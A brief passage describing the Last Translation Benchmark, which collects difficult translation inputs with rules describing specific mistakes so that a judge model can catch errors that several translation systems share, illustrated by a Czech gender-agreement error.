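Comparing systems can't catch an error they share. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for the nurses. The benchmark contains 3,456 such difficult inputs in 109 languages, each with one or more rules describing a specific mistake. With these rules, a judge model can recognise a mistake it might have made itself. The rules narrow the tolerance considerably,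 but only for mistakes someone has thought to describe.
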